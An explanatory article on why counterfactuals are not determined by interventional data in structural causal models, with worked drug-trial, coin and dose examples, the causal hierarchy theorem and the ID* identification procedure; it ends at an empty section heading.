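# Why counterfactuals are not unique across causal models that agree on all interventions

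## Structural causal models and three kinds of causal question

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, a patient who recovers after taking a drug may wonder whether she would have recovered without it. No one can observe that alternative, so it isn't obvious what would make an answer right or wrong. Statisticians and computer scientists often make such claims precise with a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each quantity in a system arises from its causes. A complete model determines an answer, or at least a probability, for every counterfactual about its variables. But two complete models can predict the same result for every possible experiment and still give different answers about this patient.

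*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) traces structural causal models to genetics, econometrics, electrical engineering and the social sciences. The version in general use today owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### A model of one treatment

Imagine a randomised trial of a drug in which 70% of the treated patients recover and 50% of the untreated ones do. Write X for treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for no drug) and Y for recovery (1 for yes, 0 for no). Here is one model that fits the trial:

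- X = U_X
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.5 + 0.2·X, and Y = 0 otherwise

U_X is a fair coin flip, and U_Y is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. These are the exogenous variables, or noise. "Noise" is a slightly misleading name, since they need not be fundamentally random. U_Y combines into one number everything that affects a patient's recovery but isn't in the model, such as age, genes and the state of her liver, with higher values for frailer patients.

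That is already a full structural causal model. The general definition, as it appears in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, has the same four parts: a set of variables inside the model, a set of noise variables outside it, one function per inside variable that computes it from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. All the chance sits in the noise. Once the noise has a value, the functions do the rest mechanically, provided no variable is directly or indirectly its own cause. (Bongers and colleagues also treat models with feedback loops, where the equations may have several solutions or none. The models here have no loops.)

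So one setting of the noise amounts to one patient, or in the general vocabulary one unit. *Counterfactuals and Their Applications*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics*, justifies this by pointing out that an individual has far too many characteristics to list, but that all of them together determine the values of the few variables the model does include. In the drug model, patients fall into three groups:

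| U_Y | Share of patients | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 50% | recovers | recovers |
| from 0.5 up to 0.7 | 20% | does not recover | recovers |
| 0.7 or above | 30% | does not recover | does not recover |

A model's causal graph shows only which variables depend on which. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here X → Y. It does not include the thresholds 0.5 and 0.7 or the distribution of U_Y.

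### Interventions and potential responses

An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. To set X to 1 in the equations, we replace the function for X with X = 1 and leave the other functions and the noise distribution unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = 1). The idea seems to have come from economics. Bareinboim and colleagues find it in work by Haavelmo from 1943, and Strotz and Wold made it explicit in 1960 under the name "wiping out". A randomised trial does much the same thing physically, because a coin toss replaces whatever normally determines who gets the drug.

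Solving the altered equations for one patient gives a value of Y called her potential response, written Y_1(u) with the drug and Y_0(u) without it, where u is her noise. A patient with U_Y = 0.62 has Y_0 = 0 and Y_1 = 1, so she would recover only with the drug. A patient with U_Y = 0.31 has Y_0 = Y_1 = 1 and would recover either way.

The proportion of patients with Y_1 = 1 gives the interventional distribution, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.7. Likewise, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5. These probabilities describe the population, whereas Y_1(u) describes a single patient u.

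Potential responses obey a consistency rule: if a patient had X = x, then her Y_x equals her actual Y, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. Without a model, this rule is the only link between what an observer records about a patient and her two potential responses, and it reveals only one of them.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

One patient in the trial, Ana, was in the untreated group and did not recover. We could ask three different questions about her.

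- A clerk with half the file in hand knows only that Ana went untreated. How likely is it that she recovered? This is P(Y = 1 | X = 0), and the answer is 50%.
- On the morning Ana enrolled, before the coin flip, how likely was she to recover if the doctors gave her the drug? This is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), or 70%.
- Ana went untreated and did not recover. Would she have recovered with the drug? This is P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).

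Bareinboim and colleagues call this classification the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. Its layers are associational, interventional and counterfactual, also called seeing, doing and imagining. Formally, the layers differ in which probabilities a question needs. Associational questions need only probabilities of recorded values, while interventional questions need probabilities under one intervention at a time. The question about Ana's missed recovery combines two incompatible settings in one expression, because X = 0 and Y = 0 describe the world in which she had no drug and Y_1 is her outcome in a world in which she had it. The do notation cannot express this combination, because it gives a separate distribution for each intervention and does not link them patient by patient.

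In the trial, seeing and doing give the same recovery rate. Of the patients whose coin assigned them the drug, 70% recover, and 70% would recover if everybody took it. The rates agree here because U_X and U_Y are independent, so learning how Ana's coin fell tells you nothing about how frail she is. Independence of the noise terms is a substantive assumption, since it amounts to claiming that the model omits no common cause of treatment and recovery.

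That claim often fails outside a trial. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, where a single noise variable U, the patient's age on a scale from 0 to 1, enters both functions. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth (U of 0.8 or more) and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below a slightly lower threshold, say 0.3, under treatment 1. In records that omit age, 37.5% of the treatment-1 patients recover (0.3 out of 0.8) and none of the treatment-0 patients do, so treatment 1 looks far better. But 40% would recover if everyone got treatment 0, and only 30% if everyone got treatment 1. The records reverse the ranking because physicians gave treatment 0 only to patients whom neither treatment could help.

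The graph marks such a hidden common cause with a two-headed edge, X ↔ Y, alongside the ordinary arrow. Park and Lee draw one whenever two functions share a noise variable or their noise terms depend on each other. Bongers and colleagues instead define all noise variables as independent and represent a common cause as one noise variable that enters two functions. Any model with dependent noise can be rewritten in that form, so the two conventions differ only in notation. The missing edges express the model's assumptions. A missing arrow rules out a direct effect and a missing two-headed edge rules out shared noise, whereas an edge that is present only allows for a dependence. Models in which every noise variable enters just one function are called Markovian, and those that allow hidden common causes are called semi-Markovian.

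### Calculating a counterfactual

Ana's third question is still open. Given the full model, the standard way to answer it has three steps, which *Counterfactuals and Their Applications* calls abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means updating the distribution of the noise given what actually happened. Ana had X = 0 and did not recover, which under the model requires U_Y to be at least 0.5. Her U_Y, which could have been anywhere between 0 and 1 before the trial, is now uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.

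Action is the surgery from before: replace the function for X with X = 1.

Prediction means recomputing the outcome in the altered model with the updated noise. With the drug, Ana recovers if U_Y is below 0.7, which has probability (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

So the model gives Ana a 40% chance of having recovered with the drug, compared with 70% for treated patients in the trial. The entire gap comes from the noise term U_Y. Prediction uses the distribution of U_Y that abduction narrowed down, and Ana's failure to recover is evidence that she is not in the robust half of the population. Drawing a fresh U_Y at the end would have given 70% again, which is the probability of recovery for a randomly chosen treated patient.

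This is also why running more trials does not settle the matter directly. A trial that treats a thousand new patients gets a thousand new values of U_Y from the whole range. Choosing patients whose records resemble Ana's helps only as far as the records capture U_Y, which is by definition what the model's variables leave out. Treating Ana next month would not settle it either, because her condition may have changed by then. *Counterfactuals and Their Applications* makes the same point with a driver who took a slow boulevard and wonders how long the freeway would have taken. Timing the freeway on a later day, or timing another driver, gives an approximation. This may be good enough to estimate the answer, but it cannot define what the driver wanted to know.

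The 40% also depends on the assumption that the intervention does not change the noise. Giving Ana the drug must not alter her age, her genes or anything else U_Y stands for. If the drug changed any of these, and recovery depended on it, the modeller would need to count that influence as part of the drug's effect.

When the data determine the noise exactly, the counterfactual answer is a single number, with no probability involved. The textbook chapter gives the example of Joe, a student in a remedial programme, with all quantities in standard deviations from the mean. Time in the programme is X, homework is H = 0.5·X + U_H, and the exam score is Y = 0.7·X + 0.4·H + U_Y. Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5, and we want to know what he would have scored with twice the homework. Abduction gives U_Y = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. Action sets H = 2, and prediction gives 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. Joe's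 three measurements and the three equations determine his noise exactly, whereas Ana's yes-or-no outcome reveals much less about hers.

An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows that the answers to the three kinds of question can differ widely within a single model. A quarter of a population has natural resistance to a disease. If treated with a drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Physicians don't observe resistance, but they prescribe the drug mainly to patients with hypertension, a symptom that only resistant patients show.

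In the survival records (seeing), 74% of treated patients and 32% of untreated patients survive. Under intervention (doing), 25% would survive if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did. In the counterfactual case (imagining), about 2% of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug, as would only about 11% of those who went untreated and lived. A health official who looked only at the survival records might order the drug for everyone, and only 25% would survive. One who looked only at the interventional figures might conclude that the physicians were doing harm, when they were mostly giving the drug to the people it helped. The counterfactual figures come from the same procedure as Ana's 40%, and no trial could sample them directly, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug.

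### When two models count as equivalent

Bongers and colleagues do this calculation in a single model, the twin model, which contains two copies of every variable and function but only one copy of the noise. In the drug trial, X and Y describe the actual world, X′ and Y′ describe the imagined one, and a single U_Y is an input to both Y and Y′. If we set X = 0 and X′ = 1, then Y′ = 1 in 40% of the cases where Y = 0, as before. The joint distribution of the two copies is the model's counterfactual distribution.

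They use this to define three senses in which two models can be the same. Two models are observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution for the variables when nobody intervenes. They are interventionally equivalent if they also agree after every intervention, on any set of the variables and at any values. They are counterfactually equivalent if their twin models are interventionally equivalent, which means the twin models agree even when the two copies receive different interventions.

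Two models can be counterfactually equivalent even if their internal variables and functions differ. For example, we can replace U_Y in the drug model with W = 1 − U_Y, so that high values now mean robust patients, and set Y = 1 if W > 0.5 − 0.2·X. The function looks different, but each patient has the same two potential responses as before, so the two models are counterfactually equivalent.

Counterfactual equivalence implies interventional equivalence, which implies observational equivalence, but neither converse holds. Park and Lee's clinic shows that observational equivalence does not imply interventional equivalence. Suppose a rival model in which a lottery gives 80% of patients treatment 1, and in which 37.5% of patients would recover on treatment 1 and nobody on treatment 0. It reproduces the clinic's records exactly. A randomised trial would distinguish the two models, because treatment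 0 cures no one in the rival model and 40% of patients in the clinic model. Models that are interventionally but not counterfactually equivalent are harder to tell apart, because by definition no intervention on their variables can distinguish them.

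## How models can agree on every experiment and disagree about one case

Two coins are enough to build such a pair of models. The example is Judea Pearl's, and Bareinboim and colleagues give a version of it in which X is a treatment and Y is recovery. In both models one fair coin decides who gets the treatment, and a second fair coin, U, enters the function for recovery:

- Model A: Y = U
- Model B: Y = X xor U

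The expression "X xor U" equals 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. The treatment has no effect in Model A, but it affects every patient in Model B, because patients with U = 0 recover only with the treatment and patients with U = 1 recover only without it.

We can check every intervention by hand. With no intervention, X and Y behave like two independent fair coins in both models, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. If we set X = 0, then Y = U in both models. If we set X = 1, then Y = U in Model A and Y = 1 − U in Model B, but half the patients recover in either case. If we set Y, X is still a fair coin, because Y does not cause X. If we set both variables, both values are fixed. The models are therefore interventionally equivalent, and a trial of any size would have the same expected recovery rate of 50% in both groups under either model.

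The models disagree about whether a patient who had the treatment and did not recover would have recovered without it. Under Model A, her U must be 0, so she would not have recovered without the treatment either. Under Model B, her U must be 1, so she would have recovered without it.

### Three models of the same trial

The trial with 70% recovery on the drug and 50% without it leaves the same kind of gap as the coin example, even though the drug does not help and harm exactly equal numbers of people.

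Each patient has two potential responses, Y_0 and Y_1, each either 0 or 1, so there are four response types. Some patients always recover, some never do, some recover only with the drug (helped) and some recover only without it (harmed). In the treated group 70% recover, so the "always" and "helped" shares add up to 70%. In the untreated group 50% recover, so "always" and "harmed" add up to 50%. The four shares must sum to 100%, which leaves three of them free, and the trial's two equations reduce that to one. Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, apply this count to any binary cause and effect. They add that observational data provide no third equation when treatment and outcome have no hidden common cause, because recovery rates are then the same whether treatment is observed or assigned.

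We can change the mix of patient types without changing either recovery rate. Suppose we replace equal numbers of patients who always recover and patients who never do with equal numbers of helped and harmed patients. With the drug, the new helped patients recover in place of the "always" patients we removed, so the recovery rate stays at 70%. Without it, the new harmed patients recover in their place, so the rate stays at 50%.

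In the threshold model of this trial, a patient recovers if U_Y is below 0.5 + 0.2·X. No patients are harmed, and Y_0 and Y_1 agree as often as the recovery rates allow. If we swap 15% of the population from each of the "always" and "never" groups, Y_0 and Y_1 become independent, as though each patient had one noise number for the untreated case and a separate one for the treated case. If we swap 30% from each, the two outcomes differ as often as the recovery rates allow. This last model needs only one noise number. An untreated patient recovers if U_Y is below 0.5, and a treated patient recovers if U_Y is 0.3 or above.

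| | Best-matched | Independent | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Helped | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Harmed | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Never recovers | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Chance that a treated patient who recovered needed the drug | 29% | 50% | 71% |
| Chance that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with the drug | 40% | 70% | 100% |

The last two rows follow from the ones above. Of the 70% who recover on the drug, the ones who needed it are the helped patients, so their share is 20/70, 35/70 or 50/70. Ana went untreated and did not recover, so she belongs to the other 50%, and the chance that the drug would have helped her is 20/50 (the threshold model's 40%), 35/50 or 50/50. In models that fit the trial, the helped share can be anywhere from 20% to 50%, but not outside that range.

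A drug could plausibly work a bit like the opposed model. For example, a hormone supplement might cure people who lack the hormone and overdose people who make plenty of their own. The difference between the three models matters to a doctor who wants to know whether the drug harms nobody or 30% of patients, though not to a health service that cares only about the number of recoveries.

### One patient at another dose

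When the outcome is numerical, the models' predictions for one person can differ by a lot. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes an imaginary trial that gives each patient a random dose t between 0 and 10 and then measures their health. At dose t, health has a normal distribution with mean m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14) and variance 1. The mean rises until dose 7 and then falls.

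Alice received dose 4 and scored 5. The mean score at dose 4 is about 7.8, and only about one patient in 400 at that dose does worse than Alice. At dose 6 the mean is about 9.7. What would Alice have scored if she had received dose 6 instead?

The most familiar kind of model adds noise to the mean, so that Y = m(T) + U, where T is the dose and U has a standard normal distribution. Alice scored 5 at a dose where the mean is 7.82, so her U is 5 − 7.82 = −2.82. At dose 6, where the mean is 9.75, she would have scored 9.75 − 2.82, or about 6.9. Her rank among the patients stays the same.

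A second model adds U at doses below 5 and subtracts it at doses above 5. The normal distribution is symmetric, so −U has the same distribution as U, and no experiment could reveal the change of sign. But under this model Alice would have scored 9.75 + 2.82, or about 12.6, which puts her near the very top.

In a third model, each patient has a random response curve with one value for every dose. De Lara draws the curves from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of doses are jointly normal. The correlation between a patient's deviations from the mean at two doses is exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between the doses. For doses 4 and 6, that is about 0.61. Alice's expected deviation at dose 6 is therefore 0.61 × (−2.82), or about −1.7, and her score there has a normal distribution centred near 8.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The model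 gives only a distribution for Alice, even though it fully specifies how doses produce outcomes. The correlation is also adjustable. If it fell off faster with distance and was only 0.14 between doses 4 and 6, the centre of her distribution would move up to about 9.4.

All three models give the same distribution of health at every dose, apart from a technicality at exactly dose 5 in the second model. An analyst who wants to change the answer for Alice has to be careful about which part of the equations to change. For example, multiplying m(T) in the first model by 1.1 changes its predictions for new trials, which the data may contradict, but doesn't change the counterfactual assumption that Alice keeps her rank.

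### What a structural model adds to the experiments

The coins, the trial and the doses all have the same mathematical structure. Experiments give a separate distribution of outcomes for each setting of the cause. A structural causal model also links these into a joint distribution, because the same noise enters the function under every setting. Probability theorists call this joint distribution a coupling of the separate distributions.

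De Lara expresses this in terms of functions. Suppose one mechanism has function f and noise U, and another has function g and noise W. Then f(x, U) and g(x, W) can have the same distribution for every x while the pairs (f(x, U), f(x′, U)) and (g(x, W), g(x′, W)) have different joint distributions. Observational and interventional predictions depend only on the distribution at each x. A question about Alice depends on the joint distribution, because answering it means using her outcome at one dose as evidence about her outcome at another.

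The causal graph restricts the possible couplings. De Lara shows that in Markovian models, where every variable has its own independent noise, the copies of a variable across the imagined worlds can depend on earlier variables only through the copies of its direct causes.

Suppose the drug in the 70/50 trial acts only through an enzyme Z, so the graph is X → Z → Y, and there are no hidden common causes. The enzyme is active in 60% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. Recovery rates are 90% among patients with an active enzyme and 40% among the others. These figures reproduce the trial's overall recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 50% without it. But a patient whose enzyme would be in the same state with and without the drug must have the same outcome either way.

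The share of helped patients is largest when the outcomes are opposed at both steps. The drug then activates the enzyme in 60% of patients and shuts it off in 20%, while an active enzyme causes recovery in 60% of patients and prevents it in 10%. The drug helps a patient if it activates the enzyme and the enzyme causes her recovery, or if it shuts off the enzyme and the enzyme would have prevented her recovery. The two noise terms are independent, so the helped share is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38. If we match the outcomes at both steps instead, the share is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The graph and the enzyme measurements therefore rule out the opposed model in which the drug helps 50% of patients, but any share from 20% to 38% is still possible.

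### Separating the tested part from the chosen part

Ordinary structural equations combine claims that experiments can test with claims they can't. For example, Y = m(T) + U specifies average responses, which a trial can check, but it also assumes that patients keep their ranks across treatments, which a trial can't check. De Lara proposes writing the model in a form that separates the two kinds of claim.

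The first step is to put each model into what De Lara calls its canonical representation. This replaces each variable's function and noise with a joint distribution of the variable's responses to all settings of its direct causes. For the 70/50 trial, it is a list of the shares of the four response types. The representation omits details of the original equations that don't affect any counterfactual, such as whether high noise values stand for frail or robust patients. De Lara proves that two Markovian models are counterfactually equivalent exactly when they have the same canonical representation.

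The second step, normalisation, uses the statistical theory of copulas, which separates how variables depend on each other from how each one is distributed. Each patient has a hidden score for each setting of the cause, and the scores for each setting follow a standard normal distribution. An increasing function then converts the score into an outcome. Experiments (or records, if the graph is right) determine this function completely, but the analyst has to choose how a patient's scores under different settings depend on each other.

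In the dose example, the outcome is m(t) plus the score, and the modeler chooses the correlation between Alice's scores at doses 4 and 6. A correlation of 1 gives her a counterfactual outcome of about 6.9, a correlation of −1 gives about 12.6, and a correlation of 0.61 gives the distribution around 8.0. In the trial, an untreated patient recovers if her score is above 0, and a treated patient recovers if her score is above −0.52. Correlations of 1, 0 and −1 between a patient's untreated and treated scores produce the best-matched, independent and opposed models, respectively, all with the same recovery rates.

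De Lara trains a neural network, whose output can only increase with the score, to learn the conversion from data. The analyst can then try many counterfactual assumptions with almost no extra computation, whereas the usual approach requires fitting a new model for each.

The choice is constrained when the cause has more than two settings. If the ranks at doses 2 and 3 are both the reverse of those at dose 1, then doses 2 and 3 must have the same ranks, so the ranks cannot reverse between every pair of doses. On a continuous range of doses, a patient's scores cannot all be independent, because the resulting curve would be too irregular to give a well-defined outcome for a randomly chosen dose.

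Most work on single cases assumes that people keep their ranks. De Lara considers this a legitimate choice but objects that authors often make it without saying so. Any model of the form "function of the causes, plus noise" implies rank preservation. So does the common assumption, made "without loss of generality", that the outcome increases with the noise. That assumption is harmless for predicting experiments, since some model that satisfies it always fits them, but for counterfactuals it selects one coupling out of infinitely many. Some further assumptions leave rank preservation as the only possibility, but they need their own defence.

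De Lara uses counterfactual fairness to show what can go wrong. By this standard, an algorithm treats a person fairly if it would have made the same decision had her sex or race been different. A different coupling could change the verdict from fair to unfair. According to De Lara, much of the literature on the standard still uses additive noise by default and does not discuss what this implies.

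### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples were all constructed to show the problem, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, in a precise sense, real systems usually have it too. They say that the counterfactual layer collapses to the interventional layer for a given model if every other model that agrees with it on all interventions also agrees with it on all counterfactuals. In that case, a scientist could run all the experiments, choose any structural model that fits the results, and use it to answer questions about single cases correctly.

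Experiments sometimes determine the counterfactuals uniquely. If a coin flip decides who is treated, and everyone recovers with the drug and no one recovers without it, then both outcomes are known for each patient and there is only one way to pair them. The pairing is also unique if 70% recover with the drug and no one recovers without it, because the drug must then help 70% of patients, and the other 30% would not recover either way.

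The possible results of the trial form a square, with the recovery rate on the drug along one side and the rate without it along the other. The two rates determine how common each response type is only on the square's four edges, where at least one rate is exactly 0% or 100%. Our trial, with rates of 70% and 50%, is well inside the square.

Under the causal hierarchy theorem, the three layers stay distinct for almost every structural causal model. The theorem covers acyclic models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. Bareinboim and colleagues represent each class of counterfactually equivalent models as a point in a finite-dimensional space. They show that the points where any layers collapse have zero volume, just as the edges of a square have zero area, and this is what "almost every" means here. The probability of drawing a model with a collapse from any smooth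 distribution over this space is therefore 0.

The counterfactual part of the proof uses the same swap as the three models of the trial. The swap takes two noise settings that give different values of some potential response and exchanges those values with a small probability. Done properly, this changes some joint distribution but leaves every interventional distribution the same. Bareinboim and colleagues apply the swap to their model of the drug that helps only resistant patients. They move a probability of 0.005 from each of two noise settings to two new ones. The new model gives the same results as the old one in every experiment on hypertension, treatment or survival, but it has a share of patients who would survive whether doctors induced or prevented hypertension that is half a percentage point higher.

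How much the theorem matters for a particular system depends on whether "drawn from a smooth distribution" describes that system well. The description seems reasonable for patients, because a recovery rate of exactly zero would be a strange coincidence. It may not be reasonable for a machine designed to respond the same way every time.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), Ibeling and Icard, two of the same authors, proved a version that does not rely on volume. They consider the space of all possible collections of interventional distributions, where two points are close if they assign nearly the same probabilities to results. They show that the points where collapse occurs form a meager set, which is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A set is nowhere dense if every region, however small, contains a smaller region that misses the set completely. The edges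 of the square are an example, since any small disc that touches an edge contains a smaller disc that doesn't. In general, neither being meager nor having zero volume implies the other. The topological version also covers models with infinitely many variables, such as time series that never end.

Its main attraction is its link to what data can establish. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests accepts it with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate when it is true, and with a probability below a fixed bound at every sample size when it is false. They assume that the experimenter gets a sample from every conceivable experiment at every step. Even then, a hypothesis is verifiable only if, whenever it is true at some point of the space, it is also true at all points close enough to it. A meager set contains no such neighbourhood, so nobody can verify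 that they are in a case of collapse. Experimental data therefore cannot verify any assumption strong enough to deliver all counterfactuals from experimental data.

A single recovery without the drug would refute the hypothesis that no patient ever recovers without it. Records of a million untreated patients, none of whom recovered, would still not verify the hypothesis, because a recovery rate of one in ten million would fit those records nearly as well.

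The same example shows that neither theorem measures how much the models can disagree. If the untreated rate really were one in ten million and the treated rate 70%, models that fit the experiments could differ about the share of helped patients by at most one in ten million. The counterfactual would still not be unique, but the disagreement would be too small to matter in practice. In the 70/50 trial, models can differ about that share by up to 30 percentage points.

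A failure to collapse also means only that at least one counterfactual is undetermined, and that one might be obscure. Ibeling and Icard largely rule this out by showing that the quantities people usually ask about, such as the probability that a treated patient who recovered needed the treatment, are undetermined outside a meager set. The share of helped patients and the chance that a patient like Ana would have recovered with the drug are both undetermined whenever some untreated patients recovered and some didn't, and the same would have been true of that group had they been treated. These quantities remain undetermined even if we know the order in time of all the variables.

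### Why more data does not help

With enough patients, we could learn from a trial that the two recovery rates are 70.0% and 50.0%. But the best-matched, independent and opposed models all predict exactly those rates, so each patient's record is equally probable under all three. The evidence therefore favours none of them, however many patients the trial includes. A Bayesian who began by thinking the best-matched model twice as likely as the opposed one would still think so after the trial.

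The missing evidence is the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) also points out that no controlled experiment can supply this. The limit would remain even if no experiment were too expensive or unethical to run. De Lara imagines that researchers could assign race at random. They could then measure its average effects, but they still could not observe what would have happened to the same individual with a different race.

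Measuring more about each patient, however, can narrow the range. Measuring the enzyme in the earlier example narrowed it from 20–50% to 20–38%, and a test that perfectly predicted who recovers with the drug would reduce it to a single value. Without such a test, each group of patients with the same measurements still has its own share that experiments leave undetermined.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found a way to get the missing equation, assuming that the cause and effect are stored in quantum systems and that the mechanism linking them is a quantum operation an experimenter can run repeatedly. The experimenter prepares the cause in a superposition of 0 and 1 and measures cause and effect jointly. The result depends on a different combination of the four response types, and together with the two usual equations it determines all of them. Ordinary runs, with the cause set to 0 or 1, can't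 do this however many times they are repeated. The method has no obvious use in a drug trial, since nobody can put a patient into a superposition of treated and untreated.

Machine learning has the same limit, because a network that fits all the data perfectly may still have learned the wrong coupling. Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, illustrate this with a risk factor and a disease. In their first model, half the population gets the disease only if exposed, a sixth gets it only if not exposed, a sixth always gets it and a sixth never does. In their second model, a third gets it only if exposed, a third always gets it and a third never does. In both models, two thirds of people would get the disease if exposed and one third would get it if not exposed.

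The two models differ on someone who fell ill without being exposed to the risk factor. Under the first, there is a 50% chance that exposure would have kept her healthy, while under the second there is no chance. An epidemiologist who is convinced that the risk factor never protects anyone will reject the first model, but that conviction has to come from knowledge of the disease, because the two models fit the data equally well.

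## Counterfactuals that experiments and the causal graph do settle

The two models of the risk factor imply different counterfactuals for an unexposed person who fell ill. But if nothing hidden links exposure to the disease, both imply that two thirds of unexposed people would have fallen ill if exposed. This is also a counterfactual, since none of these people were exposed. Statisticians call a counterfactual identified if it has the same value in every model that fits the stated data and assumptions. Quite a few counterfactuals are identified, and sometimes subtraction is enough to find the value.

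### The effect on the untreated

Suppose patients and their doctors now decide who takes the drug from the 70/50 trial. Half the patients take it, and 90% of them recover. Of the other half, 40% recover. What fraction of the untreated patients would have recovered with the drug?

The share of untreated patients who would have recovered with the drug can be calculated by combining the trial's 70% recovery rate with the 90% rate among people who take the drug. Both rates are needed because the trial's rate describes everybody, and the people who take the drug may differ from those who don't. Of 100 patients, 70 would recover if all of them took the drug. The 50 who actually take it account for 45 of those recoveries. The other 25 have to come from the 50 who go without, so half of the untreated would have recovered with the drug.

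In symbols:

- P(Y_1 = 1) = P(Y_1 = 1, X = 1) + P(Y_1 = 1, X = 0), because everyone is either treated or untreated.
- P(Y_1 = 1, X = 1) = P(Y = 1, X = 1), by the consistency rule.
- Therefore P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0) = [P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y = 1, X = 1)] / P(X = 0) = (0.70 − 0.45) / 0.5 = 0.5.

The same subtraction shows that 60% of the treated would have recovered without the drug. The drug therefore adds 30 percentage points for those who take it and would add only 10 for those who don't, which suggests that doctors are prescribing it sensibly. Although the derivation needs no assumptions about the functions, the noise or hidden common causes, it does require that the trial's patients represent the same population as the records, and that the drug works equally well whether patients choose it or are randomly assigned it. We can partly check these two assumptions against the data. Of the 100 patients,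 45 took the drug and recovered and 5 took it and didn't, so a recovery rate below 45% or above 95% among trial patients given the drug would contradict the assumptions.

The answer is no longer unique once we also use the patient's outcome. For someone who went untreated and did not recover, the chance that the drug would have helped could be anything from one in six to five in six.

It also matters that the treatment has only two values. Shpitser and Pearl (2009) point out in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* that experiments don't settle the question in general. Suppose that 100 of 300 patients choose no drug, 100 a low dose and 100 a high dose. If 210 of the 300 would recover on the high dose, including 90 who chose it, the other 120 are split between the remaining two groups in unknown proportions. The share of the no-drug group that would have recovered on the high dose could be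 anywhere from 20% to 100%.

A causal graph can let us estimate, without a trial, how often untreated people would have recovered if treated. If age accounts for every non-causal link between dose and recovery, we can average the recovery rates of high-dose patients at each age, weighted by the ages of the people who took nothing. If instead the drug works only through an enzyme, and the only hidden common cause affects treatment and recovery, we can average the recovery rates of untreated patients with and without an active enzyme, weighted by how common each state is among treated patients.

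### A procedure for any query

Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, gave a general procedure, ID*, for deciding which counterfactuals experiments determine. It takes a causal graph and a combination of events, such as "Ana went untreated, did not recover, and would have recovered with the drug". It assumes that the results of every possible experiment on the graph's variables are available, and it returns either a formula built from those results or a failure. Leaving out some bookkeeping, it has four steps:

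1. Draw one copy of the graph for each world in the query, with all copies sharing the same noise. This extends the twin model to any number of worlds.
2. Merge copies of a variable that must be equal because they have the same function, the same noise and the same values for their direct causes. If the query gives a merged variable two different values, its probability is 0.
3. Sort the remaining variables into groups, putting two variables together if shared noise connects them, directly or through a chain of other variables. The probability of the query is then a product with one factor per group, summed over any variables whose values the query leaves open.
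4. Check the inputs that each group needs. If they are compatible, an experiment that sets them gives the factor. If a group needs the same variable at two different values, the procedure fails.

For Ana, the query is X = 0, Y = 0 and Y_1 = 1. The two copies of Y can't merge, because one has X = 0 as its input and the other has X = 1. They share the noise U_Y, so they form one group that requires both values of X at once, and the procedure fails. If we drop Y = 0 from the query, only one copy of Y is left. X and Y_1 then form separate groups, so the probability of the query is P(X = 0) · P(Y_1 = 1) = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Dividing by P(X = 0) gives a 70% chance that an untreated patient in the trial would have recovered with the drug.

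A larger example from Shpitser and Pearl involves three worlds. A patient took dose x′ of one drug and dose d of another. The query is whether she would have had symptom Y if she had taken dose x of the first drug, given how an intermediate symptom Z responds to dose d of the second. The first drug acts through W (X → W → Y), the second acts through Z (D → Z → Y), and a hidden common cause links X and Y. Because she did take dose d, "Z under dose d" is the same as her actual Z. X and Y form one group, but Y's only observed direct causes are W and Z, so an experimenter can set those two and record X and Y together. The other factors come from the effect of X on W, the effect of D on Z, and the frequency of dose d, so the query is identified.

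If we add a direct arrow from X to Y, the procedure fails because Y needs dose x as an input while the same group contains the patient's actual dose x′. Tikka (2022), in *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid*, traces both versions of the graph line by line. Tikka also notes that the 2007 algorithm omits a step. Before the final check, it must remove interventions that make no difference to a group, or it may find a conflict where there is none.

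A companion procedure, IDC*, handles conditional queries, which can be identified even when the joint probability isn't. In Tikka's example, a job applicant's education affects her work experience, both affect whether she is hired, and a hidden factor links education and experience. The query is the probability that she would be hired with education x, given that her experience would then be z and that her actual education is x′. The joint probability of x′ and "experience z under education x" is not identified, but it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this conditional probability, so it cancels. This leaves the hiring rate among applicants with education x and experience z.

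### What completeness means

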